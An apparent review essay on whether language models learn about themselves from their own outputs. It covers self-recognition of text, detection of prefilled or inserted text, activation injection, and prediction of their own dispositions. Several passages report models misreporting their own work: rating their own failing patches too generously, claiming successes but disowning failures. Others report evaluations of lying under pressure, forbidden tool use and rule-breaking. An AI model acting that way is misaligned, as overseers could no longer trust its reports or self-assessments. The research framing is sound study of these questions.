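2. It rereads the 25 most recent memories and asks what the character's own actions, decisions and stated intentions reveal about the kind of person this is. It writes three sentences in answer and saves them as new memories.
3. It asks what a person like that would do in a situation like this, and saves that answer too.
4. With all of this in its context, it produces the character's next action.

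One of the simulated people, Rory, spent half an hour turning pegs and accepted $200 to tell the next participant it was enjoyable. At the second step, the model wrote that Rory follows instructions carefully, perseveres through tedious tasks, and would "accept a financial incentive to lie about his opinion". The inference takes account of the money, as Bem said it should. Rory's agreement to praise the task is evidence of how he responds to payment, but little evidence of whether he likes turning pegs.

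That written conclusion distinguishes self-perception from priming. In priming, the earlier text changes the rating directly, whereas this agent uses the earlier text to write a statement about the character, which then affects what comes next. Because the statement is visible, an experimenter could delete or reverse it to see whether the rating changes. GPT-4o wrote no such statement before rating Putin. It did explain its ratings, and the researchers published the transcripts, so someone could check how often the explanations cite the essay as a reason. The researchers used the explanations only to correct ratings that disagreed with them.

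The simulated version of the boring-task experiment, with fifty runs per condition, gave the following average ratings of enjoyment on the original scale. (The simulation raised the payments to $5 and $200.)

| Payment for praising the task | Students in 1959 | Agent following Bem's theory | Gemma 2 without the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +1.35 | +0.94 | +1.15 |
| Large | −0.05 | −0.02 | +1.33 |
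| None, and no request for praise | −0.45 | −0.46 | +0.40 |

The unaided model rated the task 0.75 and 0.93 points higher in the two paid conditions than in the control, with a standard error of about 0.2 on each difference. The amount of money made almost no difference, and the paper describes the model as showing no attitude change because its ratings lack the expected drop at the larger payment. Priming would produce roughly this pattern, since the model writes that the task was enjoyable and then rates it as more enjoyable, regardless of why it wrote that. The agent with Bem's procedure rated the task 1.40 points above the control after the small payment but only 0.44 above it after the large one, so it largely discounted praise that the money could explain.

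The procedure also changed what the agents did. In a simulation of a 1975 experiment, the experimenter told participants that they would have to eat a dead earthworm, had them wait ten minutes, and then offered to let them measure the worm instead. Of the agents following Bem's theory, 86% still chose to eat it, compared with 80% of the original participants, while the unaided model never did.

These simulations aren't evidence that language models perceive themselves spontaneously, because the researchers adjusted them by hand until the known results appeared. Early versions of the characters kept finding the pegs meditative, so the researchers gave them a memory of being bored. The researchers also had to state repeatedly that $5 was a small sum. An agent built on Festinger's theory, which looks for conflicting thoughts and resolves them, produced much the same ratings (+0.92 for the small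 payment and +0.09 for the large one). So even a perfect match to the human pattern, in GPT-4o or any other model, wouldn't show which procedure produced it.

### Does the result hold for newer models?

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the choice experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the finding rests on GPT-4o. The unaided Gemma 2 is the nearest thing to a second case. It took no account of payment, which plays a similar role to choice, but it is a much smaller model and was playing a character instead of answering for itself.

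Lehr and colleagues found a clear effect of choice in their first two pilots but not in the next two, and they suspected that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in between. They also noticed that GPT-4o seemed to evaluate Putin more negatively on some accounts than on others on the same day. In the second study they therefore ran conversations in sets of six, one from each condition, on the same account and day. This protects the comparison between conditions but doesn't show that the effect would hold if the model changed.

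Some effects of irrelevant context are smaller in newer models. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* compared how GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated a suspect's guilt when given the same evidence in different orders. Both gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last, but the difference was substantially smaller in GPT-5.2. If the effect of writing an essay about Putin follows the same trend, newer models' attitudes will shift less afterward. It is harder to guess whether apparent choice would still matter. A more capable model might be better at ignoring its essay when told to, but also better at understanding that an essay written under orders is weak evidence of its author's views.

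## Does a model know which outputs are its own, and does it judge them fairly?

A model that infers its dispositions from a record of outputs has to assume that it produced those outputs. If a researcher writes eight gambles into a cautious model's assistant turns and the model takes them for its own choices, it will wrongly conclude that it is risk-seeking, even though its reasoning from the record is correct. If it instead disowns gambles it really made, it will describe itself as if the record didn't contain them.

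In the example of the ten gambles, a reader who is certain that the model made all ten choices ends up 81% confident that it is a risk-taker, up from 2%. If there is an even chance that some other assistant from the same population made them, the reader should end up midway between the two, at about 41%. Authorship matters here only because it is evidence of the model's disposition, so ten choices by another copy of the same model, given the same prompts, would be just as informative.

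The labels on a conversation's turns can be false, so a model can check whether it wrote a turn only by recognizing its own style or opinions in the text, or by comparing the text with some internal trace of what it was going to say. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) argue in *Know Thyself?* that a model's answers to personality questions are less convincing if it can't recognize its own outputs.

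### Picking its own text out of a lineup

Two 2024 studies reached opposite conclusions about whether models can recognize their own outputs. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize news articles, then showed each model two summaries of the same article and asked which one it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time when the other summary came from a human or one of the other two models. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time.

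The models did much worse when they saw one summary at a time. Llama 2 put the chance that it had written a summary at about 72%, whoever the author was. GPT-4's average estimate was at most 20%, even for its own summaries.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, tested ten models with a method based on a bank's security questions. The models wrote questions whose answers they expected to recognize as their own. All ten then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The researchers found no consistent self-recognition. Weaker models tended to pick the answers of stronger models, which tended to pick their own. The pattern was roughly the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred.

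So the models seemed to be choosing the best answer, regardless of which model wrote it. That would also explain part of the earlier result, in which human judges rated GPT-4's summaries the best of the three models', and Llama 2 could not tell its own summaries from those of either GPT model. On a few of the security questions, some models picked their own answers more than 90% of the time, but usually because those answers had a recognizable pattern. Llama 3 70B, for instance, often opened by complimenting the user, which an outside reader could also learn to spot.

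Bai and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They used 1,000 texts of about 100 words and another 1,000 of about 500 words, with each model writing a tenth of them. The models correctly judged whether they had written a text an average of 82% of the time for the short texts and 72% for the long ones. A model that always denied authorship would have been right 90% of the time. When asked to name the author from a list of all ten, the models did about as well as chance. On the long texts, they named a GPT or Claude model in 97.7% of their guesses, though those models had written only 40% of the texts.

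Some of these failures reflect confusion about model names more than an inability to recognize text. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that "gpt-5" could not be a real option because OpenAI had not released it yet. GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, identified itself as Claude in half the trials when asked who it was, and it claimed nearly half of all the texts as its own. The yes-or-no test is also poor at detecting weak recognition. When only one text in ten is its own, a model with slight evidence of authorship should still answer "no" almost every time. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok all answered this way.

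### Why the studies disagreed

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) trace much of the dispute to how researchers presented the texts. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. A model either chose between two texts or judged texts one at a time after being told that it had written half of them. The texts appeared either in the user's message or in assistant turns, as though the model had just produced them.

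When models chose between two texts, their judgments of which was their own correlated closely with their judgments of which was better. Their accuracy at recognizing their own text approached 100% against authors that people rate much lower on a public leaderboard, and fell below 50% against authors that people rate higher. But the difference in ratings accounted for only about a quarter to a third of the variation in each model's accuracy. St. Amand and colleagues therefore estimated how accurate each model would be against an author with the same rating as itself.

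| How the texts appeared | Models above chance against an equally rated author |
|---|---|
| Two texts, in the user's message | 21 of 23 |
| One text, in the user's message | 19 of 23 |
| Two texts, in assistant turns | 12 of 12 |
| One text, in an assistant turn | 8 of 12 |

(The counts treat a model tested with and without written reasoning as two models.) Most models therefore have some ability to recognize their own text, beyond a preference for good writing. However, the last row matches the situation of a model looking back at an earlier answer, and every estimate there was within five percentage points of chance. St. Amand and colleagues also didn't control for the length or correctness of the texts, so some of the ability in the other rows may come from cues like these.

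Training easily improves a model's ability to recognize its own text, but it can also teach the model to claim another model's text. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on a small set of examples, and the improvement carried over to formats and subjects not included in the training. They also trained GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, to claim text written by a Qwen model. When judging competing answers, it then ranked the Qwen model's answers 1.14 places higher on average, so its preference followed what it had learned to identify as its own.

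### Recognizing itself, or recognizing an assistant

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger open model from Meta, recognizes its own outputs better than most of the models above. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed it one-sentence news summaries and asked whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for those written by people. But it was about as confident that it had written summaries by its base model, the version trained only to predict text, before any training as an assistant.

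G. also had the model write summaries in the voices of various characters, then asked it, as the ordinary assistant, whether it had written them. The model claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05, although the same weights had produced both. G. concludes that the model is recognizing the voice of the assistant, the character that its later training mainly shaped.

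A model that sorts its record this way would draw biased conclusions about itself. It would accept some behavior by other assistants as its own and disown its own out-of-character behavior, which is the evidence most likely to contradict a generic self-description. For example, if a usually cautious model had gambled recklessly in one conversation, it might reread the transcript and conclude that something else had written it.

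Models' answers may understate what their activations contain. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, trained a simple classifier on the activations of four small open models as they read news summaries. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen summary by the model above a randomly chosen one by a person, was at least 0.98 for every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This held even when the model saw the summary without the article. However, telling a model's summaries from a person's is easier than telling them from another model's, and the result doesn't show that the model itself can use this information to answer a question.

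### Lower uncertainty on its own text

Models also react differently to their own text even when nobody asks them who wrote it. At every step, a model assigns a probability *p* to each word that could come next. The entropy of these probabilities, H = −Σ *p* log *p*, measures how uncertain the model is about the next word. It is zero when one word is certain and about 0.69 when only two words are possible and they are equally likely.

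G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models from different developers answer the same twenty prompts, then measured each model's uncertainty (entropy) as it read all the answers. Every model was least uncertain on its own answers. If one developer's model wrote more predictable prose, all five would have been least uncertain on that model's answers. The result was the same when the researchers told all five models to play a pirate or a scientist. Placing the text in an assistant turn lowered the entropy further, so both the text and the assistant label affected it.

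The gap between a model's own text and other models' text grew with model size, from about zero at around 2 billion weights to between 0.1 and 0.4 at around 70 billion. G. and Lindsey acknowledge that even their largest models were well behind the best available.

Base models showed no gap. In the Llama test, the base model read answers written by its chat version, so they weren't strictly its own. OLMo-3 provides cleaner evidence because each version read text it had produced itself. It is an open model whose developers publish a version from each stage of training. Its base version also showed no gap. A gap appeared after training on example answers, but only for text in assistant turns. It spread to other formats after training on which of two answers people prefer, and widened after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

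A model usually produces words that it considers likely, so its own text contains few surprises for it. G. and Lindsey found an internal pattern that tracks how surprising the latest word was, and pushing the pattern up or down made the model more or less uncertain about the next word. Unsurprising text could therefore make a model more confident without the model representing who wrote it, so it's a stretch to say that a model recognizes itself in these experiments. The signal would be useful for self-perception only if the model could draw on it when asked about authorship.

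### Did the model mean to say that?

To test explicit reports, G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and then report whether someone had prefilled the opening. The model tends to settle on a particular food before it writes its first word, and its entropy rose when they forced its answer to begin "Haggis is". In the five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, it gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone had prefilled the opening.

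G. and Lindsey then changed the model's internal record of the question without touching the visible text. A language model stores intermediate results for every word it has read and uses them as it writes. The researchers replaced the results stored for the vague question with those for a specific one, "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The probability that the model reported a prefill fell below 0.01 in four of the five areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. When they made the opposite swap, the model reported a prefill in an answer it had written freely, in all eight areas they tried.

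The replacement worked even when made after the answer was complete. So the model seems to compare its answer with what the question had led it to plan, but only when it has to give a verdict. Only part of the replacement affected the patterns for surprise and uncertainty. That part alone left the verdict unchanged, while the rest reproduced the whole effect. So on this task, the explicit report uses a different mechanism from the one that lowers the model's uncertainty on its own text.

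That doesn't hold for every explicit report. In a separate study, G. pushed the same model's activations along a direction associated with entropy, which raised its probability of claiming a summary from about 0.05 to 0.99, whether the model or a person had written it. The two results are compatible because the tasks give the model different evidence. In the haggis test, the question that prompted the answer is still in the context, so the model can compare the answer with its plan. When the model sees only a summary, it has nothing to compare it with and has to rely on how the text reads.

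Lindsey had earlier run a simpler test of intention on nine Claude models. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically answered that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the exchange while injecting the concept of bread into the model's activations as it read the original sentence, before the word appeared. The model now often accepted "bread" as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. He used 50 pairs of sentences and words, with two controls. In one, he injected an unrelated concept to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. In the other, he injected the right concept only after the word, which did not make the model more willing to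 accept it. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested. In Opus 4.1, it peaked at a different depth from the one that worked best for detecting injected concepts, so the two abilities probably don't share a mechanism.

The invented reasons resemble those of Johansson and Hall's participants, who defended a photograph they had rejected. Those participants were given only a false record, whereas Lindsey also changed the model's internal states. The transcript was the same with and without the injection, so an outside reader would have had no reason to change its verdict. The model's verdict did change, so it depended on more than the visible text.

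It's less clear that the model was remembering an intention. Lindsey points out that it might instead have worked out afresh what it would have said. Since the model was already representing the concept of bread, the word could have looked like a natural response to the sentence. The model also doesn't need to have kept anything from one turn to the next, because it can recompute its earlier states from the conversation. A second copy given the same text would arrive at the same states.

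This limits where such a comparison can help. If a user pastes an old answer into a new conversation without the question, the model can't reconstruct what it was going to say. A memory file that reads "gambled 8 times in 10" contains even less information.

### Foreign answers to harmless questions

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests how often a model notices that somebody has changed its record. It uses 1,527 trivial choices, such as tea or coffee, because a model might reject obvious misbehavior on principle without noticing that it came from elsewhere. The researchers asked each question in seven ways and kept only those that a model answered the same way every time. They then inserted text favoring the other option, such as praise for blockbusters when the model consistently preferred indie games.

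They inserted the text in three places: the model's written reasoning, roughly the first 25 words of its answer, and a complete earlier turn. They then asked the model whether any of its side of the conversation had come from somewhere else. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

Four of the eight models detected foreign text more often than chance. Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm, but it flagged only 9% to 35% of the inserted text, depending on where the text was. The average of its success rates on foreign and genuine text, called balanced accuracy, was between 55% and 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. With stronger prompting, it flagged 95% of the foreign reasoning, but warning models about prefills also produced false alarms.

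Most participants in the photograph experiment also failed to notice the false record, but unlike Claude, they were not asked about it directly at the time.

Across all the models and kinds of insertion, how well a model detected the foreign text was barely correlated (0.08) with how often it departed from the inserted preference. The table gives the two mismatched outcomes for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Location of the foreign text | Flagged it but followed it | Departed from it without flagging it |
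|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Detecting inserted reasoning and departing from it seem to depend on different cues. When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Claude models flagged it far more often but were not consistently more likely to depart from it. Whether the text opposed the model's preference strongly affected departures in every model, but had a weaker and less consistent effect on detection. A model that goes back to indie games after inserted reasoning that praises blockbusters may just be answering as it usually does, without suspecting that someone else wrote the praise.

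When an experiment plants a false record of a model's earlier choice, the model may contradict the choice without recognizing it as foreign, or go along with it without believing the choice was its own. Researchers who want to know whether a self-report follows the record need to ask the model separately about its disposition and about whether it wrote the record. They should also write the false record in the model's own style.

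### Claiming credit

With longer pieces of work, a model's judgment of authorship can depend on whether the work succeeded. Wang and colleagues gave models records of attempts to fix software bugs and asked whether the work was theirs. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, claimed successful attempts more readily than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied that almost any of the attempts were its own, including most of its successes. Leftover formatting also affected the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden tags that software had added to GPT-5.2's messages, and its verdicts changed substantially when the researchers removed the tags.

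The preference for successful work might come from the tendency to claim whatever looks good, which St. Amand and colleagues found in shorter texts. Whatever the cause, a model that claimed its successes but not its failures would overestimate its ability, even if it reasoned perfectly from the outputs it claimed, and could therefore make flattering predictions about itself.

### Rating its own work

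Accepting a piece of work as its own can also make a model a worse judge of it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write patches, or code changes meant to fix a reported bug, and then rate how likely each patch was to be correct. They used the software's own tests to determine which patches worked. They presented the same patch either in a new conversation, as part of the user's message, or in the model's own turn.

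Here AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. It was 0.99 when the patch came from the user in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same turn in which it wrote it. When the patch was in the model's own turn, ratings rose mainly for patches that didn't work.

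The position of the patch alone didn't cause the error. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches written by GPT-5 but presented as Claude's own, the score stayed at 0.99. Khullar and colleagues found the same pattern across other pairs of models, which generally gave their most generous ratings to their own code in their own turn. Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect. When models rated the risk of insecure patches, each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author.

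The ratings of code partly answer a question left open by the essay experiments. Cummins and colleagues had denied that a model can meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's. The ratings show that a model can respond differently to the same words depending on whose turn they are in. They also show that it can treat its own words differently from another model's, even though most models are poor at telling the two apart when shown a single text in an assistant turn.

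A model asked how good it is at fixing bugs, with its patches still in its own turns, would be using the right evidence but grading the failures too generously. If a user pasted the same patches into a new conversation, with nothing marking them as the model's own, it could grade them almost perfectly but would have little reason to treat them as evidence about itself. Telling the model that it wrote the patches might give it that reason without distorting the grades, since the statement alone barely changed the ratings. However, Khullar and colleagues did not ask models to draw conclusions about their own ability.

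## Does a model learn more from its own record than an outside reader does?

The simplest case of a model inferring something about itself from its own text involves the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the text is. A model gives each possible next word a probability. The software running the model raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, rescales the results to add up to one, and picks a word at random according to these new probabilities. If a model gives three words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, which makes the text more predictable. A temperature of 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%, so unlikely words appear more often.

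The software applies the temperature setting after the model has finished its calculation, and a developer can choose a different setting for every request. The model can therefore only infer its temperature from the words that come out.

### A sentence about elephants

Comșa and Shanahan tried to get Gemini Pro 1.0, an early Google model, to infer its own sampling temperature. When they asked directly, the model usually denied having a temperature and sometimes misread the question as being about body heat. They got better results by asking it to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from that whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

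Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection in a "lightweight" sense. They define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Here the temperature shapes the sentence, the model reasons about the sentence, and the reasoning produces the report. They contrast this with a case where a later Gemini model wrote a poem about elephants and then said its creative process included reading the poem aloud several times. The model could not have done that, and was most likely imitating the way human writers describe their work.

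Comșa and Shanahan's argument rests partly on a view like Carruthers's, that people read their own minds the way they read other people's. If that counts as introspection in people, then a model that reads its own sentence and reasons about it is doing something similar. They did not set out to measure how often Gemini was right, and they say it was sometimes wrong.

### The sleeping patient

Song and colleagues reply with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the thermometer, and asks whether they have a fever. The person reads the thermometer and answers correctly. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused the answer, so this meets the lightweight definition, but few people would call it introspection.

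They also have a practical objection. Introspection would be valuable in a model because it could replace outside evaluation. A model that infers its sampling temperature from a sentence it wrote doesn't do this, since anyone can ask it for a sentence and judge the temperature from that. Their definition therefore requires the model to have an advantage over third parties. A model would have one if it read its temperature from internal settings that an outsider could reach only with a probe that takes a lot of computation.

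In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two newer Gemini models for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The prompt requested a factual sentence, a crazy one, or neither. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, regardless of the actual temperature. The models were judging the style of the sentence, which in this experiment came mostly from the instruction.

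Song and colleagues then compared three ways of judging the temperature of sentences written at the lowest and highest settings. The model judged its temperature right after writing the sentence, the same model judged the sentence in a separate prompt, or a different model judged it. The models that wrote the sentences did no better than the other models.

However, none of the judgments was more accurate than guessing. Aoki and colleagues later summarized this experiment as showing that an outside model can infer the temperature, but the accuracy figures don't support that. The chance-level accuracy counts against inner access, because a model that could sense its temperature would have done better than chance. It is little evidence of how well models read a record, since no judge inferred the temperature from this one. These reports also don't meet Comșa and Shanahan's definition, which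 requires accuracy.

*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) describes a maximum likelihood method for estimating a text's temperature. It uses a language model to calculate how probable the text would be at each temperature, then picks the temperature that makes the text most probable. If the 60% word in the example above turned up in 78 of 100 picks, the estimate would be about 0.5. The method works on any text, including text written by people. Most of the collections Mikhaylovskiy measured had estimates close to 1, with jokes at 1.1 and Python code at 0.9. So an outsider with a long enough text and a model's probabilities can estimate the temperature better this way than by asking the model to reflect on its style.

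### Competing definitions

Other researchers have used different definitions. The table compares four definitions and shows whether a correct guess about temperature, based on the model's own sentence, would satisfy each one.

| Proposed by | What a self-report needs | Would the correct guess count? |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | It is accurate, and the internal state caused it | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | It comes from a more reliable process than any that a third party could use at the same or lower computational cost | No, since anyone can read the sentence |
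| Lindsey | It is accurate and depends on the state, without going through the model's output, and the model represents the state as its own before reporting it | No |
| Singh and colleagues | It depends on internal states beyond what the input provides, and on representations that are about those states | No |

Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not enough. A model uses its hidden states to label a film review as positive, as it does for every task, but nobody thinks it is introspecting. They compare true introspection to a program obtaining descriptions of its own variables as well as using them. They say they are criticizing claims of a dedicated inner faculty, and that the standard for introspection is easier to meet if it is understood as self-interpretation.

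The best definition depends on its purpose. Comșa and Shanahan's separates grounded reports from made-up ones, which matters to a user who will never read the transcripts. If a model rereads a long conversation and correctly reports that it has been giving in too easily, that report is useful to the user. Song and colleagues' definition is better for a developer who has the transcripts and wants to know whether the model can add anything to them. It is also the one that tests the self-perception hypothesis, because a model that knows itself only by observing its own outputs should have no advantage over an outside observer.

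If a model reasons about itself in text that the user can't see, it has evidence that the user lacks. The developer can usually read that text, though, so whether the model's access is privileged depends on who the outside reader is.

### Predicting behavior from a record

Dispositions are harder to know than a temperature, which is one number that somebody sets. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can predict their own dispositions, using nine behavioral evaluations and nine models. They ran three of the models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) with written reasoning both on and off and counted each setting separately, for a total of twelve.

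The researchers measured a rate for each condition in each evaluation. In the pushback evaluation, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a different one. They then asked for a prediction of each rate, out of 100 such situations, and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

The correlation, *r*, shows whether the predictions rise and fall with the measured rates. It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for no relationship. Here is an invented example with four subjects.

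| | Anatomy | Chemistry | History | Law | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate of giving in | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | |
| Prediction A | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | +1.0 |
| Prediction B | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% | +0.2 |
| Prediction C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Undefined, scored as 0 |

Prediction A gets a perfect score even though it is 17.5 percentage points too low on average, because it correctly identifies where the model is weakest. Blandfort and Pawar measure this kind of average error separately. Prediction B gets law and chemistry right but swaps anatomy and history, and most of the real results are about as accurate as Prediction B.

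A perfect predictor wouldn't reach +1 either, because the measured rates are noisy. A rate of 25% measured on 20 questions has a standard error of about ten percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated the highest correlation the noise would allow for each model on each evaluation, and dropped the cases where the measurements were too unreliable or never varied.

The table gives the average correlations. In the rows marked "itself", the model is predicting its own behavior, and the other rows are controls.

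| Evidence available | Whose answer, and about whom | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
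| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |
| The other models' measured behavior | Nobody | +0.53 |

Models given only a description can predict almost nothing about where they will misbehave. Reading a record of their own behavior helps, and reading the exact questions helps a little more, but in each case a control that doesn't depend on self-knowledge scores at least as well. The average rate of the other models in each condition, shown in the last row, predicts a model's behavior better than the model's own answers to any question it was asked.

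Some of these gaps are less impressive than they look. Given the test questions, asking about the model and asking about AI agents in general are effectively tied. They differ by 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of asking about the model is −0.10 to +0.03. The +0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes noise that remains in a single model's answers. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers against every model's behavior. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the behavior of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with the behavior of the others.

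In another check, six smaller models answered questions about one another, given only the model's name and no record to read. On exam accuracy, the other five models all predicted Llama-3.3-70B's strong and weak subjects better than Llama did.

### Was there anything to know?

If all models behaved alike, self-knowledge and general knowledge of AI assistants would give the same predictions, and these experiments couldn't separate them. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's behavior that is specific to it as

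1 − (*r*ₚ / *c*)²

where *r*ₚ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the best correlation that the noise allows. With *r*ₚ = 0.6 and *c* = 0.9, the share would be about 56%.

On exam accuracy the share is only about 4%. Most models score lower on the same subjects, so a model could hardly show self-knowledge there even if it had any. The share is about 10% on an evaluation where models can earn more points by choosing an answer they believe is wrong, and about 97% on one where the model works as an airline's agent and customers press it to break the rules. Failing to beat the controls is therefore much more informative in the airline case. These shares are upper limits, because a model might have stable peculiarities that it could never report.

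The evaluations also differ in how the record helped. This table compares the model reading its own record with Claude Sonnet 4 reading the same one. (The ninth evaluation, of blackmail, leaks and letting someone die, had no such test.)

| Behavior | The model itself | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Treating people differently by age, sex or race | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | +0.20 | +0.35 |
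| Answering exam questions correctly | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| Giving up a correct answer under pushback | +0.38 | +0.37 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | +0.44 | +0.48 |
| Breaking the airline's rules | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Passing the airline's customer to a human | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Lying under pressure | +0.21 | +0.66 |

Claude's overall lead was 0.10, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.19, and much of it comes from the evaluation of lying. On the airline's rules, where there was the most model-specific behavior to know, the models did better than Claude. This is weak evidence, because each model had only seven conditions in that evaluation, and correlations across seven points vary a lot by chance.

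### Every model reads every record

Claude Sonnet 4 may have won because it is a better forecaster than some of its competitors. If so, a model could have privileged access to itself and still lose. To separate forecasting skill from any privileged access, Blandfort and Pawar had six of the smaller models each read the records of all six, including its own, in five of the evaluations.

The researchers turned each model's record into a conversation in which the user's turns asked about conditions and the assistant's turns gave the measured rates. They gave each conversation to all six readers, with an opening message that named the model it described and explained that the rates were real measurements. Each reader then predicted that model's rates in conditions the conversation had left out. Six readers and six records made 36 pairings in each evaluation, and in six of them the reader was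 given its own record.

Models' predictions from their own records correlated with the measured rates at +0.24 on average, and their predictions from another model's record at +0.25. Comparing each model only with itself gave a difference of zero overall, and between −0.06 and +0.02 in every evaluation. Telling a model that the record was its own also made no difference. The labeled record did better than the same record without a label in 13 of 30 cases.

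This is the most direct test of the self-perception hypothesis in the literature on dispositions. Unlike Bem's observers, the outside readers have exactly the same evidence as the model. Each reader's accuracy in predicting itself is compared with its accuracy in predicting other models, so general skill at prediction can't be mistaken for self-knowledge. If a model had useful knowledge of its dispositions stored in its weights, it should have predicted itself better than it predicted other models. If it reads its record as anyone else would, the two accuracies should be equal.

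A tie can have more than one cause, though. Correlations of about +0.25 mean that none of these readers learned much from the records, and a small advantage could be hard to see when they all do poorly. In some cases the readers' answers hardly varied, and the score came mostly from the researchers' statistical adjustments.

The form of the record matters too. These models read lists of rates, not text they had written. A transcript contains a model's phrasing and reasoning, and G. and Lindsey found that models are less uncertain when they read their own text. A model might therefore learn something from its own transcripts that another reader would miss, but tests that use only lists of rates can't show whether it does.

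The experiment shows that a model given its own record gains no more from it than outside readers do. It also doesn't show what a model does when it isn't given the record, so models might never consult their earlier outputs on their own before describing themselves. The experiment covers only small and mid-sized models, and the researchers ran it on the conditions set aside for choosing their settings rather than on the final test conditions.

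Reading its own record improved a model's correlation by 0.13 over what it guessed without the record. The gain was 0.08 when Claude Sonnet 4 was the reader, and 0.24 when the smaller models read about one another. If models already knew something about themselves, the record should have added less for them than for outside readers. The comparison with the smaller readers roughly fits that pattern, but it is not evidence of self-knowledge, because models that started with more knowledge should also have had the higher correlation after reading, and they didn't.

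### Signs of something extra

A few results don't fit a complete tie. When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves added some information beyond the average behavior of the other models. The additional correlation was +0.12, mostly from the evaluations of demographic bias and pushback. Blandfort and Pawar caution that a model could get this gain without any self-knowledge, by reading the questions more carefully than the other models did.

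They also found what they call an answerer signature. On exam accuracy, models that saw the questions and predicted a named model's score did much better when the name was their own (+0.41, against +0.21 for other names). But their predictions about other models fitted their own behavior (+0.28) better than the named model's behavior (+0.21). Reading a question apparently triggers some of the processing the model would use to answer it, and this influences its prediction about any model. The effect is a kind of inside information, but the model doesn't seem to identify it as information about itself. The advantage also did not reappear in the final test conditions.

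Two other studies found clearer advantages on a different kind of question. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each one. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. The explanations corrected 11% to 37% of the errors the predictors made without them. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger.

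So the model's explanations contained information that the question and answer alone did not, but some were misleading. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men instead of steering it into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it did take action and steered the car into the men. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were misleading enough to lead every predictor to the wrong answer.

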